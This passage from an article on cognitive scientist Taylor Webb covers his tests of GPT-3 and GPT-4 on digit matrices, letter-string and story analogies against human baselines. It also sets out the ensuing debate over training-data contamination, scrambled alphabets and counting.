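# Taylor Webb's cognitive-science approach to evaluating large language models

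## Who Taylor Webb is and what his tests are meant to show

Taylor Webb is a cognitive scientist who studies abstract reasoning in people and in artificial neural networks. Since 2022 he has tested large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much as a psychologist tests volunteers. He and his co-workers write new puzzles, give them to a model and to a group of people, and compare the scores and the mistakes. They want to know whether a model that solves a puzzle has worked out the rule or reproduced something from its training text. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most of a set of analogy problems. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, and other researchers soon disputed what its results meant.

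Webb studied the brain before he studied language models. His curriculum vitae lists a degree in neuroscience and another in music composition from the University of Southern California, then a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience from Princeton, which he finished in 2018 under Michael Graziano. Most of his papers with Graziano concern attention and awareness. He began studying reasoning during a postdoctoral year with the Princeton neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and continued at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from 2019 to 2024. There he worked with the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who study analogy, and with Hakwan Lau on how people judge their own confidence.

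Webb described two lines of work in his profile on the website of UCLA's Reasoning Lab. He built neural networks that model analogy and other higher mental processes, starting from images. He also used ideas from cognitive science to design networks with a built-in bias towards certain kinds of solution. These systems were designed with reasoning in mind, but GPT-3 was not designed to solve analogies, which helps to explain why Webb and colleagues called their GPT-3 results "extremely surprising".

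After UCLA he worked at Microsoft Research, and in 2025 he joined the psychology department of the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. There he and four other cognitive scientists and linguists wrote a position paper, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). They argued that neural networks now combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, abilities that researchers had long cited as evidence that human minds rely on symbols.

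He has since moved back to Princeton. In February 2026 BRAMS (2026), a Montréal laboratory for research on music and the brain, still introduced him as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal. On July 1 Princeton University advertised for staff to join a "Webb Lab" in the Princeton Neuroscience Institute and study how training data and network design shape the mechanisms inside language models (*Research Specialist II*, 2026). Li and Webb's (2026) preprint on the same subject, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, lists Princeton as his only affiliation. An undated entry in Mila's directory still lists him as an associate member.

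### Why a high score is ambiguous

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. They adjust the parameters to make the right token more probable, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained the original version on more than 400 billion tokens, largely from the web. Developers then usually train the model further, partly on human ratings of its answers, so that it responds sensibly to requests. This training doesn't specifically target analogy, but human writing is full of analogies, and Webb and colleagues think that predicting it accurately probably requires an ability to appreciate them.

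Webb wanted to know whether a language model could solve puzzles zero-shot, meaning with no training on that type of puzzle and no worked examples in the prompt (the text a user supplies). People can often solve a type of puzzle the first time they see it. Earlier neural networks for analogy puzzles had trained on large collections of them, sometimes millions, so a good score showed only that a network could learn the task from massive practice.

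However, it is hard to be sure that a language model has had no practice. A large scrape of the web can easily include published psychological tests, exam-preparation sites and discussions of the answers. Researchers use the term "training-data contamination" when the training text contains test problems or close copies of them. A high score could then mean that the model can solve problems of that sort, or that its training text contained the questions with their answers.

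In the simplest case, a model copies an answer verbatim from its training. It might also answer by approximate retrieval, which means adapting similar training material instead of working out the rule. This is hard to distinguish from analogy, because a person who reasons by analogy also uses a familiar case to handle a new one. But approximate retrieval depends on how closely the new problem resembles the stored material, so accuracy should fall as the resemblance fades. Analogical reasoning depends on relations, which can stay the same while everything on the surface changes. To tell them apart, a tester therefore has to change the surface and keep the relations, as Webb's critics did when they scrambled the alphabet.

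### Analogy and the letter-string puzzle

Analogical reasoning is solving a problem by finding the relations it shares with another problem and carrying them over. In a standard example from Holyoak's early research, Mary Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when a single ray strong enough to do it would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. People rarely find it unaided, but they find it more often after reading about a general who cannot send his whole army to a fortress down one mined road, and so splits it into small groups that arrive from several sides. Although rays and soldiers are nothing alike, in both stories weak forces converge on one point.

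Psychologists value analogy problems because they measure fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, rather than acquired knowledge. The usual test is Raven's Progressive Matrices. *Language models and psychological sciences*, a review of psychological tests on AI systems, calls it a "gold standard". Each item is a three-by-three grid of geometric figures with the last one missing. The test-taker has to find the rules that govern the rows and columns and supply the missing figure. People who do well on visual analogies also tend to do well on verbal and mathematical ones.

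A model's high score on one analogy test probably predicts less about its performance on another than a person's score would. In 2022, Webb and colleagues relied on the correlation between people's scores on such tests when they took success on one text-based matrix test as evidence of the core capabilities behind analogy. But in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, their reply to two critiques, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) wrote that cognition consists of separable processes, and that there is no particular reason to expect these to vary together in artificial systems as they do in people. They were explaining a failure, but the point applies equally to a success.

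The puzzle at the centre of the later dispute is much simpler than Raven's grids. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string of letters change into another and has to change a new string in the same way:

*a b c d* becomes *a b c e*; what does *i j k l* become?

The solver first compares the two strings in the example and sees that only the last letter changes, from *d* to *e*. The solver then describes that change without mentioning *d* or *e*, as replacing the last letter with its successor in the alphabet. Applied to the new string, this rule turns *l* into *m*, so the answer is *i j k m*. Someone could also answer *i j k e*, using the rule "replace the last letter with *e*". That rule fits the example too, but it reuses a specific letter instead of the relation between letters. In their 2024 reply, Webb and colleagues counted answers from less abstract rules as errors, while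 granting that the rules themselves were valid.

Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell introduced these puzzles to evaluate computer models of analogy. They were especially interested in what psychologists call re-representation, where the solver has to revise a first description of the problem to see the analogy. If the target in the same example is *i i j j k k l l*, a solver who keeps treating single letters as the units will change only the final *l*, while one who regroups the string into pairs will change the whole last pair and get *i i j j k k m m*.

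The puzzles suit language models because they are plain text, they require almost no knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet, and a short program can generate hundreds of them. They are also open to the charge of contamination, since the alphabet is among the most familiar sequences in text and such puzzles had been in print for decades. Mitchell herself became one of the critics of Webb's conclusions, and she was still discussing how to measure machine cognition better in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

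### The method as an argument

Webb and his co-authors do not present their method as a single argument. A reconstruction from the 2022 paper and the 2024 reply has four premises:

1. Success on a kind of problem that did not exist before the test is not recall.
2. The scores and error patterns of people on the same problems show how hard the problems are and which abilities they tap.
3. A failure on an altered version of a task counts against the ability only once the tester has ruled out failures of the other skills that the version needs.
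4. Behaviour alone does not settle how the model does it.

If all of these hold, and a model solves newly made analogy problems about as well as people do, with similar mistakes, then the model has some zero-shot ability to solve analogies. A lower score on an altered version does not refute that finding until somebody explains the drop. Webb calls such an ability "emergent", meaning nobody directly trained the model to have it.

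Webb tests models on new problems to avoid mistaking memory for reasoning. For the 2022 study, his team invented the Digit Matrices, grids of digits in plain text that follow the rules of Raven's test, and inferred that GPT-3 could not have encountered problems of that type before. The grids were new, but their rules came from a well-known test. New grids rule out a stored answer, but they are weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, since a model might adapt related material. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in their *Response* (2023), judged the study's methods "insufficient to evaluate a capacity for true, zero-shot reasoning". Webb and colleagues replied that it was simply not plausible that their new materials, or highly similar ones, had been on the internet.

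Human comparison groups prevent a different error, which is reading too much or too little into a raw score. If a model solves 60 per cent of a new set of puzzles, nobody can say whether that is good without a human baseline, the scores of a group of people on the same problems. If students average 50 per cent, the model's mistakes are poor grounds for denying that it reasons at all. The pattern of mistakes is also informative. People find matrix problems harder as the number of different relations in them grows, and easier when extra cues point to the right match. A model whose accuracy rises and falls on the same kinds of problem is plausibly responding to the same features. This inference is not conclusive, because complicated problems are harder for almost any solver. Hodel and West question the comparison with humans itself. In a footnote to the *Response*, they accept human standards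 only for the sake of argument, and decline to endorse them for language models until someone has justified the comparison.

Interpreting a model's failures takes as much care as interpreting its successes. A test can require a skill it isn't meant to measure, which psychologists call an auxiliary task demand, and a tester who overlooks it may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability. Webb and colleagues compare the problem to testing young children or nonhuman animals. A three-year-old who fails a spoken puzzle, for example, may not have understood the words. In the dispute over scrambled alphabets, the skill in question was counting. A defender of the models could explain away any failure by naming some extra skill, so an explanation of this kind needs its own test. The tester can supply the missing skill and see whether the failure goes away, or use a comprehension check, a simple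 question that shows whether the model can follow an altered convention, such as a scrambled alphabet, at all.

The last premise means that solving the problems people solve does not show that a system thinks the way people think. Webb and colleagues note that people tend to break a hard matrix problem into smaller parts and deal with them separately, whereas GPT-3 might, because of its scale, handle the whole problem at once. GPT-3 certainly did not acquire the ability as people do, since it needed orders of magnitude more text than any person encounters, and they describe whatever it has acquired as "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence". The same caution applies to the claim that a system cannot be reasoning simply because it was trained to predict text, since the training objective does not show what the network computes to meet it.

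This premise also shows that "analogical reasoning" is ambiguous. It can mean an ability, for which behavioural tests are the right evidence, or the process of finding relations and carrying them over, which good scores support but don't establish. The title of the 2022 paper allows both readings, and some of the dispute that followed arose because people read it differently. By 2024 Webb and colleagues had written that a full account would have to go beyond behaviour and examine the internal mechanisms, which his laboratory now does. In July 2026 Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still described the science of whether AI reasons as "far from settled".

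## New problems and human comparison in the 2023 GPT-3 study

Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy problems, using grids of digits, letter strings, pairs of words, and short stories. They used text-davinci-003, a version OpenAI had tuned on human ratings, and set it to always give its most probable answer. They compared its scores with those of people, many of them UCLA students. The grids and letter strings were new, but the word pairs and stories came from published psychological tests, so success on those is weaker evidence that GPT-3 wasn't recalling answers from its training data.

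### The Digit Matrices

The Digit Matrices keep the rules and layout of Raven's test but use digits instead of shapes. In the examples below, commas separate cells and slashes separate rows.

| Rule | What it requires | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same digit fills each row or column | 5, 1, 9 / 5, 1, 9 / 5, 1, ? | 9 |
| Distribution-of-3 | The same three digits appear in every row or column, in a different order | 6, 2, 4 / 2, 4, 6 / 4, 6, ? | 2 |
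| Progression | Digits rise or fall by 1 or 2 along the rows or columns | 3, 5, 7 / 1, 3, 5 / 5, 7, ? | 9 |
| Logic (OR) | One row or column contains every digit found in the other two | 7, 74, 4 / 97, 9748, 48 / 9, 98, ? | 8 |

In the second example, the first two rows both contain 2, 4 and 6, but in different orders and with no steady rise or fall. The last row has 4 and 6, so the missing digit is 2. The last column also has 4 and 6, which confirms the answer.

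Harder problems combine up to five rules by giving each position within a cell its own rule. In the grid 71, 89, 63 / 69, 73, 51 / 53, 61, ?, the left-hand digits fall by 1 down each column, so the last cell begins with 4. Each row's right-hand digits are 1, 9 and 3 in some order, so the last cell ends with 9, and the answer is 49. Logic problems use a single rule, which may also be AND (keep only the digits that two cells share) or XOR (keep only those that appear in one of the two). In half of the logic problems, matching digits line up from cell to cell. In the other half, their positions are shuffled, which makes the rule harder to spot.

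GPT-3 received each grid as plain text, with an open bracket where the answer belonged and no instructions or examples. Forty students worked online for course credit. They read instructions, saw one example with a constant rule, then did 32 problems with one to three rules or a logic rule. For each problem, they typed an answer, then picked one from eight options. The team left out three other students who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to be answering at random.

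The study found that GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.88 times the students' when both had to produce the answer themselves (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91). The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If students got 60 per cent of a set right, for example, this odds ratio would put GPT-3 at about 74 per cent. GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of problem, although the best student got every problem right.

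The gap was much larger for multiple choice, with an odds ratio of 6.27, but the students chose an option themselves, whereas the researchers calculated the probability GPT-3 assigned to each option and counted the most probable as its choice. The generated answers are the fairer comparison and are also very hard to get right by luck.

### Letter strings, word pairs and stories

For the letter strings, the team combined six kinds of change with six kinds of generalization. The changes include replacing the last letter with its successor, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters that are out of order. A generalization is a systematic difference between the new string and the example. The new string's letters might come in pairs, run backwards or have an *x* between them. In a separate set, the solver had to apply a change in letters to words. For example, if *a b c* becomes *a b d*,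 then *cold cool warm* becomes *cold cool hot*. GPT-3 did well on these too, though its performance varied with the kind of change.

Fifty-seven students each did 28 of these problems. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs (1.34 to 2.31), but most of that lead came from problems with no twist. Each added twist cut GPT-3's odds roughly in half and the students' by about a third. Problems with twists require re-representation, and GPT-3 showed some ability to do this.

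GPT-3's score also depended on the wording of the prompt. The main test opened with "Let's try to complete the pattern:" and put each string in brackets. GPT-3 did worse when the team removed that opening line or wrote the puzzle as an ordinary sentence, though in both cases it stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average. The ratio of 1.76 therefore applies to GPT-3 with one prompt, and a different format could have shrunk or removed its lead.

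The word problems have the form "vegetable is to cabbage as insect is to what?", with *beetle* and *frog* as the options. The team used four existing collections, with 774 problems in total. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on two of them, and beat the estimated average of high-school students on a third, from the SAT, the American college admissions test. It scored slightly below people on the fourth, where both did worse when the two pairs of words were far apart in meaning.

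Older versions of GPT-3 did better on some of these tasks than on others. In the supplement to their preprint, Webb and colleagues reported that a version trained further on computer code did well on digit and letter problems but scored close to chance on word problems, while the original model did relatively well on word problems. They suspected that training on code had helped with regular strings of symbols but made the model worse at handling everyday relations.

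People clearly outperformed GPT-3 on story analogies. Each problem involved choosing which of two stories was the better analogy for a first story. In one first story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the matching story, a country is attacked by its neighbour with badly aimed missiles. The country sells the neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. In the wrong answer, the country sells the computers first, to secure the promise, and the neighbour later attacks anyway. The two possible answers share most of their events but differ in what causes what.

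GPT-3's odds of choosing correctly were 0.37 times those of 54 students, 15 of whom made no mistakes. GPT-3 did better than chance when the stories shared similar characters. When they came from different domains, as with the hawk and the country, its advantage over chance was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). GPT-4, which the team tested only on this task, did better than GPT-3 in both conditions, and the team expected larger models to improve further.

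The team also ran informal tests of whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a practical problem. On the tumour problem, it first proposed placing a radioactive source inside the tumour. After reading a story about a general who splits up his army, it proposed aiming several weak rays so that they meet at the tumour. When the story appeared with two irrelevant ones, GPT-3 returned to its first idea, but it used the analogy again after a hint that one of the stories might help. People behave in much the same way. GPT-3 could name the year and journal of the original experiment, so the problem was not new to it, but it also succeeded with less well-known stories about repairing a light bulb.

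GPT-3 did worse on the gumball problem, which psychologists had originally given to children. The children had to move gumballs from a nearby bowl to one out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane, a sheet of stiff paper and a cardboard tube. They first heard a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles. In one version, the genie pulls the far bottle closer with a magic staff, and children who hear it usually pull the far bowl closer with the cane. GPT-3 instead proposed cutting up the tube, making a rope out of paper strips and pulling on the cane, none of which would move the gumballs. In another version, the genie rolls up a magic carpet and uses it as a chute. GPT-3 came close to the right answer here and rolled the paper into a tube, but added unnecessary steps.

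Webb and colleagues blamed weak physical reasoning rather than weak analogical reasoning, because GPT-3 could match up the parts of the story and the problem when asked. The evidence is a little more mixed than they suggest. They write in the published paper that GPT-3 identified all the major correspondences, but they note in the supplement that it missed the specific match between the staff and the cane, answering "the rope and walking cane" instead. The children also had real objects in front of them, which probably helped. Weak physical reasoning is a plausible explanation, but the team did not test it separately.

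### Were the problems really new?

Testing with new problems matters because a model can score well on problems from its training text and fail on unfamiliar ones. *Large language models aren’t people* (Heaven, 2023), an article in MIT Technology Review, described the engineer Horace He's test of GPT-4 on problems from a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems posted before 2021 and none of the ten posted afterwards. Its training text stopped in 2021, so the obvious explanation is that it had memorized the earlier solutions.

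In their *Response*, Hodel and West argue that Webb's team did not rule out this explanation. They consider a test "zero-shot" only if both the problems and variants of them are new to the model. They point to the journal's peer-review file, where Webb's team accepts that GPT-3 may have been trained on other letter-string puzzles because a number of webpages discuss them. Webb's team had asked GPT-3 to describe such puzzles and found no sign of knowledge about them in its answers. Hodel and West consider this weak evidence. They asked ChatGPT a similar question and it gave examples, though they grant that ChatGPT was trained on more data than GPT-3.

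The objection is fair for letter strings. Mitchell's web essay *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* gives sample puzzles from her early work with Hofstadter, and some contain paired letters or an *x* between letters. Two of the six twists in Webb's "new" set therefore had close precedents, even though the individual problems were new. But the published puzzles are written as ordinary sentences, with a description of how one string changes and then a question about another. GPT-3 did worse when Webb's team used a sentence of that kind, whereas the familiar wording should have helped if it had been relying on memories of published puzzles. This is only weak evidence against memorization, since prompt format can affect a model for many reasons.

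Hodel and West's case is weaker for the Digit Matrices. They quote Webb telling MIT Technology Review that "we really can't conclude much of anything" when test items are in the training data. In Heaven's report, Webb was talking about published school and professional exams, and he had built the matrices from scratch to avoid that problem. Webb and colleagues added in their 2024 reply that the matrices involve unusual reorderings of the digits 1 to 9, the most common number sequence.

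Hodel and West concede that outsiders can rarely prove that something is absent from a model's training data, but they argue that this difficulty does not justify claiming zero-shot reasoning. But if "new" means that nothing similar exists anywhere, no test could qualify, and the problems would not be new to the students either, since many have probably seen number puzzles before. A more useful standard is that a problem is new if remembering an answer would not help solve it. The Digit Matrices meet this standard, though approximate retrieval remains possible, and the success of the version trained on code suggests that practice with regular symbols helped.

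Webb's problems stopped being new once his team put them online, where later models could train on them. The replication by de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, should therefore be read with some caution. They gave the same matrices and letter strings, and an enlarged set of stories, to Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The effects on matrices and stories were in the same direction as in the original study and again statistically significant. The letter-string result did not replicate, because Mixtral failed to beat the human baseline. The replication shows that the matrix result was not limited to one of OpenAI's models, and gives more reason to treat the letter-string advantage as fragile.

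### Is the digit task the same as Raven's test?

Melanie Mitchell raised a different objection in *On analogy-making in large language models*, a January 2023 commentary on the preprint. According to Hodel and West's *Response*, Mitchell denied that the digit problems match Raven's in complexity and difficulty. Someone taking Raven's test has to pick out the shapes and notice that size or colour matters before looking for a rule, but a Digit Matrix removes that step. Mitchell told Heaven that the GPT-3 paper was "a well-done study" but that solving digit matrices "does not equate to solving Raven's problems", and noted that GPT-4 scored below people on ConceptARC, Mitchell's own analogy test.

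The 40 students tested by Webb's team made errors on the digit problems at about the same rate as 80 people in an earlier study had on Raven's, and both groups found the same types of problem hard. The team inferred that both tests probably draw on the same core reasoning. This is good evidence about people, but it may not apply to machines. People recognise shapes with little effort, so removing the shapes might hardly change the difficulty for them and still make the task far easier for a machine.

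Webb and colleagues state that their task does not test reasoning from images, which makes the disagreement narrower than it looks. GPT-3's result is evidence that it could find abstract rules in digits that somebody had already arranged for it. Later authors have not always kept this distinction. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), for instance, describes the task as Raven's matrices "presented in textual format". Martha Lewis and Mitchell have since also tested altered matrices and stories in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

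Mitchell also objected to the word "accuracy" because it implies that each puzzle has one right answer. Suppose *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver must change *l k j i* in the same way. One reasonable answer is *m k j i*, which moves the letter nearest the end of the alphabet one step forward. Another is *l k j h*, which changes the last letter in the direction the string is already going. Webb's team marked GPT-3 and the students by the same key, so strict marking lowers both scores, but it could still distort the comparison if one of them gave reasonable answers missing from the key more often than the other.

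### What a comparison with people can prove

The 2023 study compares GPT-3 with students in two ways, which support different conclusions. One comparison shows whether GPT-3 scores higher or lower than students, and the other shows whether the same problems are hard for both.

Most of the attention went to performance levels. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at GPT-3 large language model* (2023) came from one expert, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey. He called the paper "fascinating" and thought emergent behaviour might be one path to artificial general intelligence, but urged caution about building bigger systems before anyone understood what was happening. Heaven found more doubt among researchers. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind warned that psychological tests rest on assumptions that may not hold for language models. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist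 at Cambridge, thought it reasonable to measure how well a system does a task, but not to infer general abilities from the result.

Hodel and West use adults and children to illustrate the problem with comparing levels of performance. Adults would probably beat children on these puzzles. If scoring below a comparison group counted against zero-shot reasoning, children would seem to lack it, though we know they have it. Hodel and West conclude that a comparison with humans can neither support nor refute a claim of zero-shot reasoning.

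The example shows that a lower score proves little, but it is a weaker objection to the study's main argument, which doesn't depend on GPT-3 outscoring people. A system that correctly answers many new problems, when guessing would almost never succeed, can solve problems of that kind whether students average 40 per cent or 90. The students' scores show how hard the problems are. Hodel and West use human scores similarly in their experiment with scrambled alphabets, where good scores show that the altered puzzles are fair. Their objection does count against treating "better than undergraduates" as a measure of general reasoning ability, since the same score may reflect a broad ability in a student and a narrow one in a model.

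Patterns of error give better evidence of how a system solves problems than overall accuracy does. The study used a correlation to compare GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem with the students'. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. It was 0.39 across 32 types of matrix problem and 0.70 across 41 types of letter string. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for, about 15 per cent for matrices and 49 per cent for letter strings. The letter-string figure leaves out most of the 252 possible types because too few people had tried them.

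The same features made problems harder for both GPT-3 and the students, but they affected GPT-3 much more, a difference the correlation hides. When the digits in logic problems did not line up, the students' odds of success fell by about half and GPT-3's fell by 94 per cent. Progression rules cut the students' odds by 59 per cent and GPT-3's by 93 per cent.

Even a close match between GPT-3 and people would have more than one explanation. Hodel and West suggest that people write down fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model has less to learn from on those problems. In one of Webb's additional experiments, the team gave matrices in order of increasing difficulty to GPT-3 and to 47 other students. Both then handled up to five rules with little loss of accuracy. Both also did worse than before on progression problems, probably because they had just solved two distribution-of-3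 problems and mistook the new rule for the old one. A shortage of hard examples in the training text would not predict this drop, but a simple tendency to repeat a recent pattern might. GPT-3 had its earlier problems and answers in the prompt, so this was no longer a zero-shot test.

Webb's later work uses human data to find out where models go wrong. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues found that models which take both images and text could describe complicated pictures but failed at counting. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues investigated why by measuring how long people took on three visual tasks. They assumed that people take longer on pictures they have to examine step by step, and predicted that models would do worst on those pictures.

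In the first task, people and models such as GPT-4o had to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. In the second, they counted up to eight shapes, and in the third, they judged whether a rotated character was the same as another or its mirror image. The models were less accurate where people were slower, with correlations of −0.73 for the figures, −0.97 for counting and −0.88 for rotations of up to 90 degrees.

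The accuracy of people and models also correlated on the geometric figures, at 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.70 for letter strings in the GPT-3 study. Budny and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models lacked a process that people use. People and models can therefore find the same problems hard but solve them in quite different ways. Reaction times gave the team information about this that accuracy alone could not.

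They then tested the explanation by changing the task and the models. Giving each overlapping shape its own colour helped the models count but made no significant difference to people, which suggests that the models tracked shapes by naming them in words. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning counted separate, differently coloured shapes with 99.7 per cent accuracy, and a model that could crop and rotate images with software tools solved nearly all the rotation problems. Neither the extra training nor the tools significantly improved counting when the shapes overlapped, because cropping cannot easily separate them and words do not show where one ends and the next begins.

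## Scrambled alphabets and the dispute over counting

Counting was also the main issue in the dispute over Webb's letter-string puzzles. When critics rearranged the alphabet, GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed problems that most people could still solve. Webb's team replied that the models had trouble counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, and that this did not mean they could not reason by analogy.

### How the altered puzzles work

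The critics' puzzles are counterfactual variants, which keep a task's logic but change a familiar convention. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 such tasks. They asked for sums in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, and swapped the knights and bishops in chess openings. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

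That conclusion holds only if the two versions are about equally hard and the model interprets the new convention correctly. The team added comprehension checks to test the second condition. For base 9, they asked the model for the whole number after a given one.

Hodel and West scrambled the alphabet as follows (in groups of five here, to make positions easier to count):

*xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e*

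Suppose *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*. What does *j r q a* become? In the scrambled alphabet, *w* comes right after *k*, so the last letter has moved forward one place. The letter after *a* is *h*, so the answer is *j r q h*. In the ordinary alphabet, changing *k* to *w* follows no obvious rule.

In a harder version, *x y l k* becomes *x y l b*. The letter *k* is fourth in the list and *b* is sixth, so the last letter has moved forward two places. Applying the same change to *j r q a* gives *j r q v*, because *a* is fourteenth and *v* is sixteenth. A person can work this out by running a finger along the list, but a language model that has to answer at once cannot write the positions down.

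### What the critics found

Hodel and West gave 121 students at the University of Washington 18 problems each. A third of the problems were Webb's originals, a third used steps of two in the ordinary alphabet, and a third used steps of two in the scrambled one. Webb had expected the altered problems to be much harder for people too, but the students did about as well on them as on the originals.

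GPT-3's accuracy on the scrambled problems fell below 10 per cent for four of the six kinds of change. GPT-3 did about as well as before only when removing a repeated letter or sorting letters. Hodel and West suggest that these two tasks were easier because the question already contained every letter of the answer.

Their comprehension check was weak. They gave GPT-3 the same puzzles in the scrambled alphabet with steps of one, and concluded that it could process the alphabet because it mostly kept at least 30 per cent of its original accuracy. That threshold is low, and the check was itself an analogy problem instead of a simpler question.

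Lewis and Mitchell tested altered letter strings in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), then added matrices and stories in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For the letter strings, they recruited 263 people online and made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, as well as alphabets of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 per cent across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 45 for GPT-4 and 35 for GPT-3.5. People's scores stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the models' scores dropped, most sharply with symbols.

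The gap was smaller on harder puzzles because people struggled too. When the new string had one added twist, such as doubled letters, people averaged 36 per cent and GPT-3 averaged 33 per cent, although GPT-3's average excludes the symbol versions. People's accuracy fell sharply when a puzzle combined symbols with a twist.

The matrix tests involved 301 people and the story tests 245. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

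| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices, original layout | 72 | 81 |
| Digit Matrices, blank moved to a random cell | 77 | 48 |
| Matrices with symbols instead of digits | 70 | 79 |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78 | 100 |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78 | 72 |
| Stories, right answer paraphrased | 70 | 72 |

Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, which supports Webb, since GPT-4 evidently did not need familiar digits to find the rules. The symbol set left out progressions because symbols have no natural order. Moving the blank hurt GPT-4's performance badly, even though it correctly located the blank in a simple grid all nine times. GPT-4 may have depended on the usual layout, where the answer comes last and a model can produce it by continuing the text.

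On the stories, GPT-4 did at least as well as people overall, but the order in which the answers appeared affected only GPT-4's answers. Webb's data showed the same bias, as GPT-4 got 16 of 18 correct when the right answer came first and 11 of 18 when it came second. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4's overall score from 86 per cent to 72 and people's from 78 to 70. With only 18 stories, Lewis and Mitchell could not tell whether GPT-4's larger drop was more than chance.

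The University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025) concluded that GPT models "often rely on superficial patterns rather than deep comprehension". This fits the results from moving the blank and changing the story order better than it fits the results from the symbol matrices. The study's journal title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, is narrower than the preprint's and matches what the researchers tested.

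Children can also handle unfamiliar alphabets. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared 42 children aged seven to nine with 62 adults and four models. The children, adults and models attempted five simple puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then the same kinds of puzzle in Greek letters and in a list of keyboard symbols. The table shows the percentage correct.

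| Group or model | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four fell behind them with symbols. The models sometimes gave a literal answer that neither adults nor children gave, such as changing *g h* to *g c* because *a b* had become *a c*. However, the team limited each answer to ten tokens, too few to work through a puzzle step by step.

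### Webb's reply

Webb and colleagues published their reply in *PNAS Nexus* in May 2025. They gave scrambled-alphabet problems with steps of one or two to GPT-4 and to 196 people recruited online. GPT-4 got 21.7 per cent right when it answered directly. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people (p = 0.92 for the difference).

The team did not tell GPT-4 to use code, nor did it mention that positions mattered. In one example, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, and the task is to change *k w b f* in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a short program that stored the alphabet as a list and looked up each letter's position. The last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 (counting from zero), so GPT-4 described the rule as moving the last letter two places forward and answered *k w b t*.

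Further tests support the counting explanation. The same version of GPT-4 scored 22.5 per cent when the team told it not to run code, so the improvement came from the code and not from some other difference between the versions. Without code, GPT-4 correctly named the interval between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8 per cent of the time, for intervals from −2 to 2. It did a little better when allowed to reason in words before answering, but still worse than people.

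The team also checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the answers, because this version was trained on data up to December 2023, after Hodel and West had published their problems. An older version, with data ending in April 2023, did about equally well without code. The version with code was also about as accurate on a new alphabet, beginning *n h v b o p*, as on the original one. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain its success.

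Webb and colleagues therefore regard counting as an auxiliary task demand and cite Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) on the general problem. Code removed the need for GPT-4 to count but did not reveal the rule.

### Does counting explain the failures?

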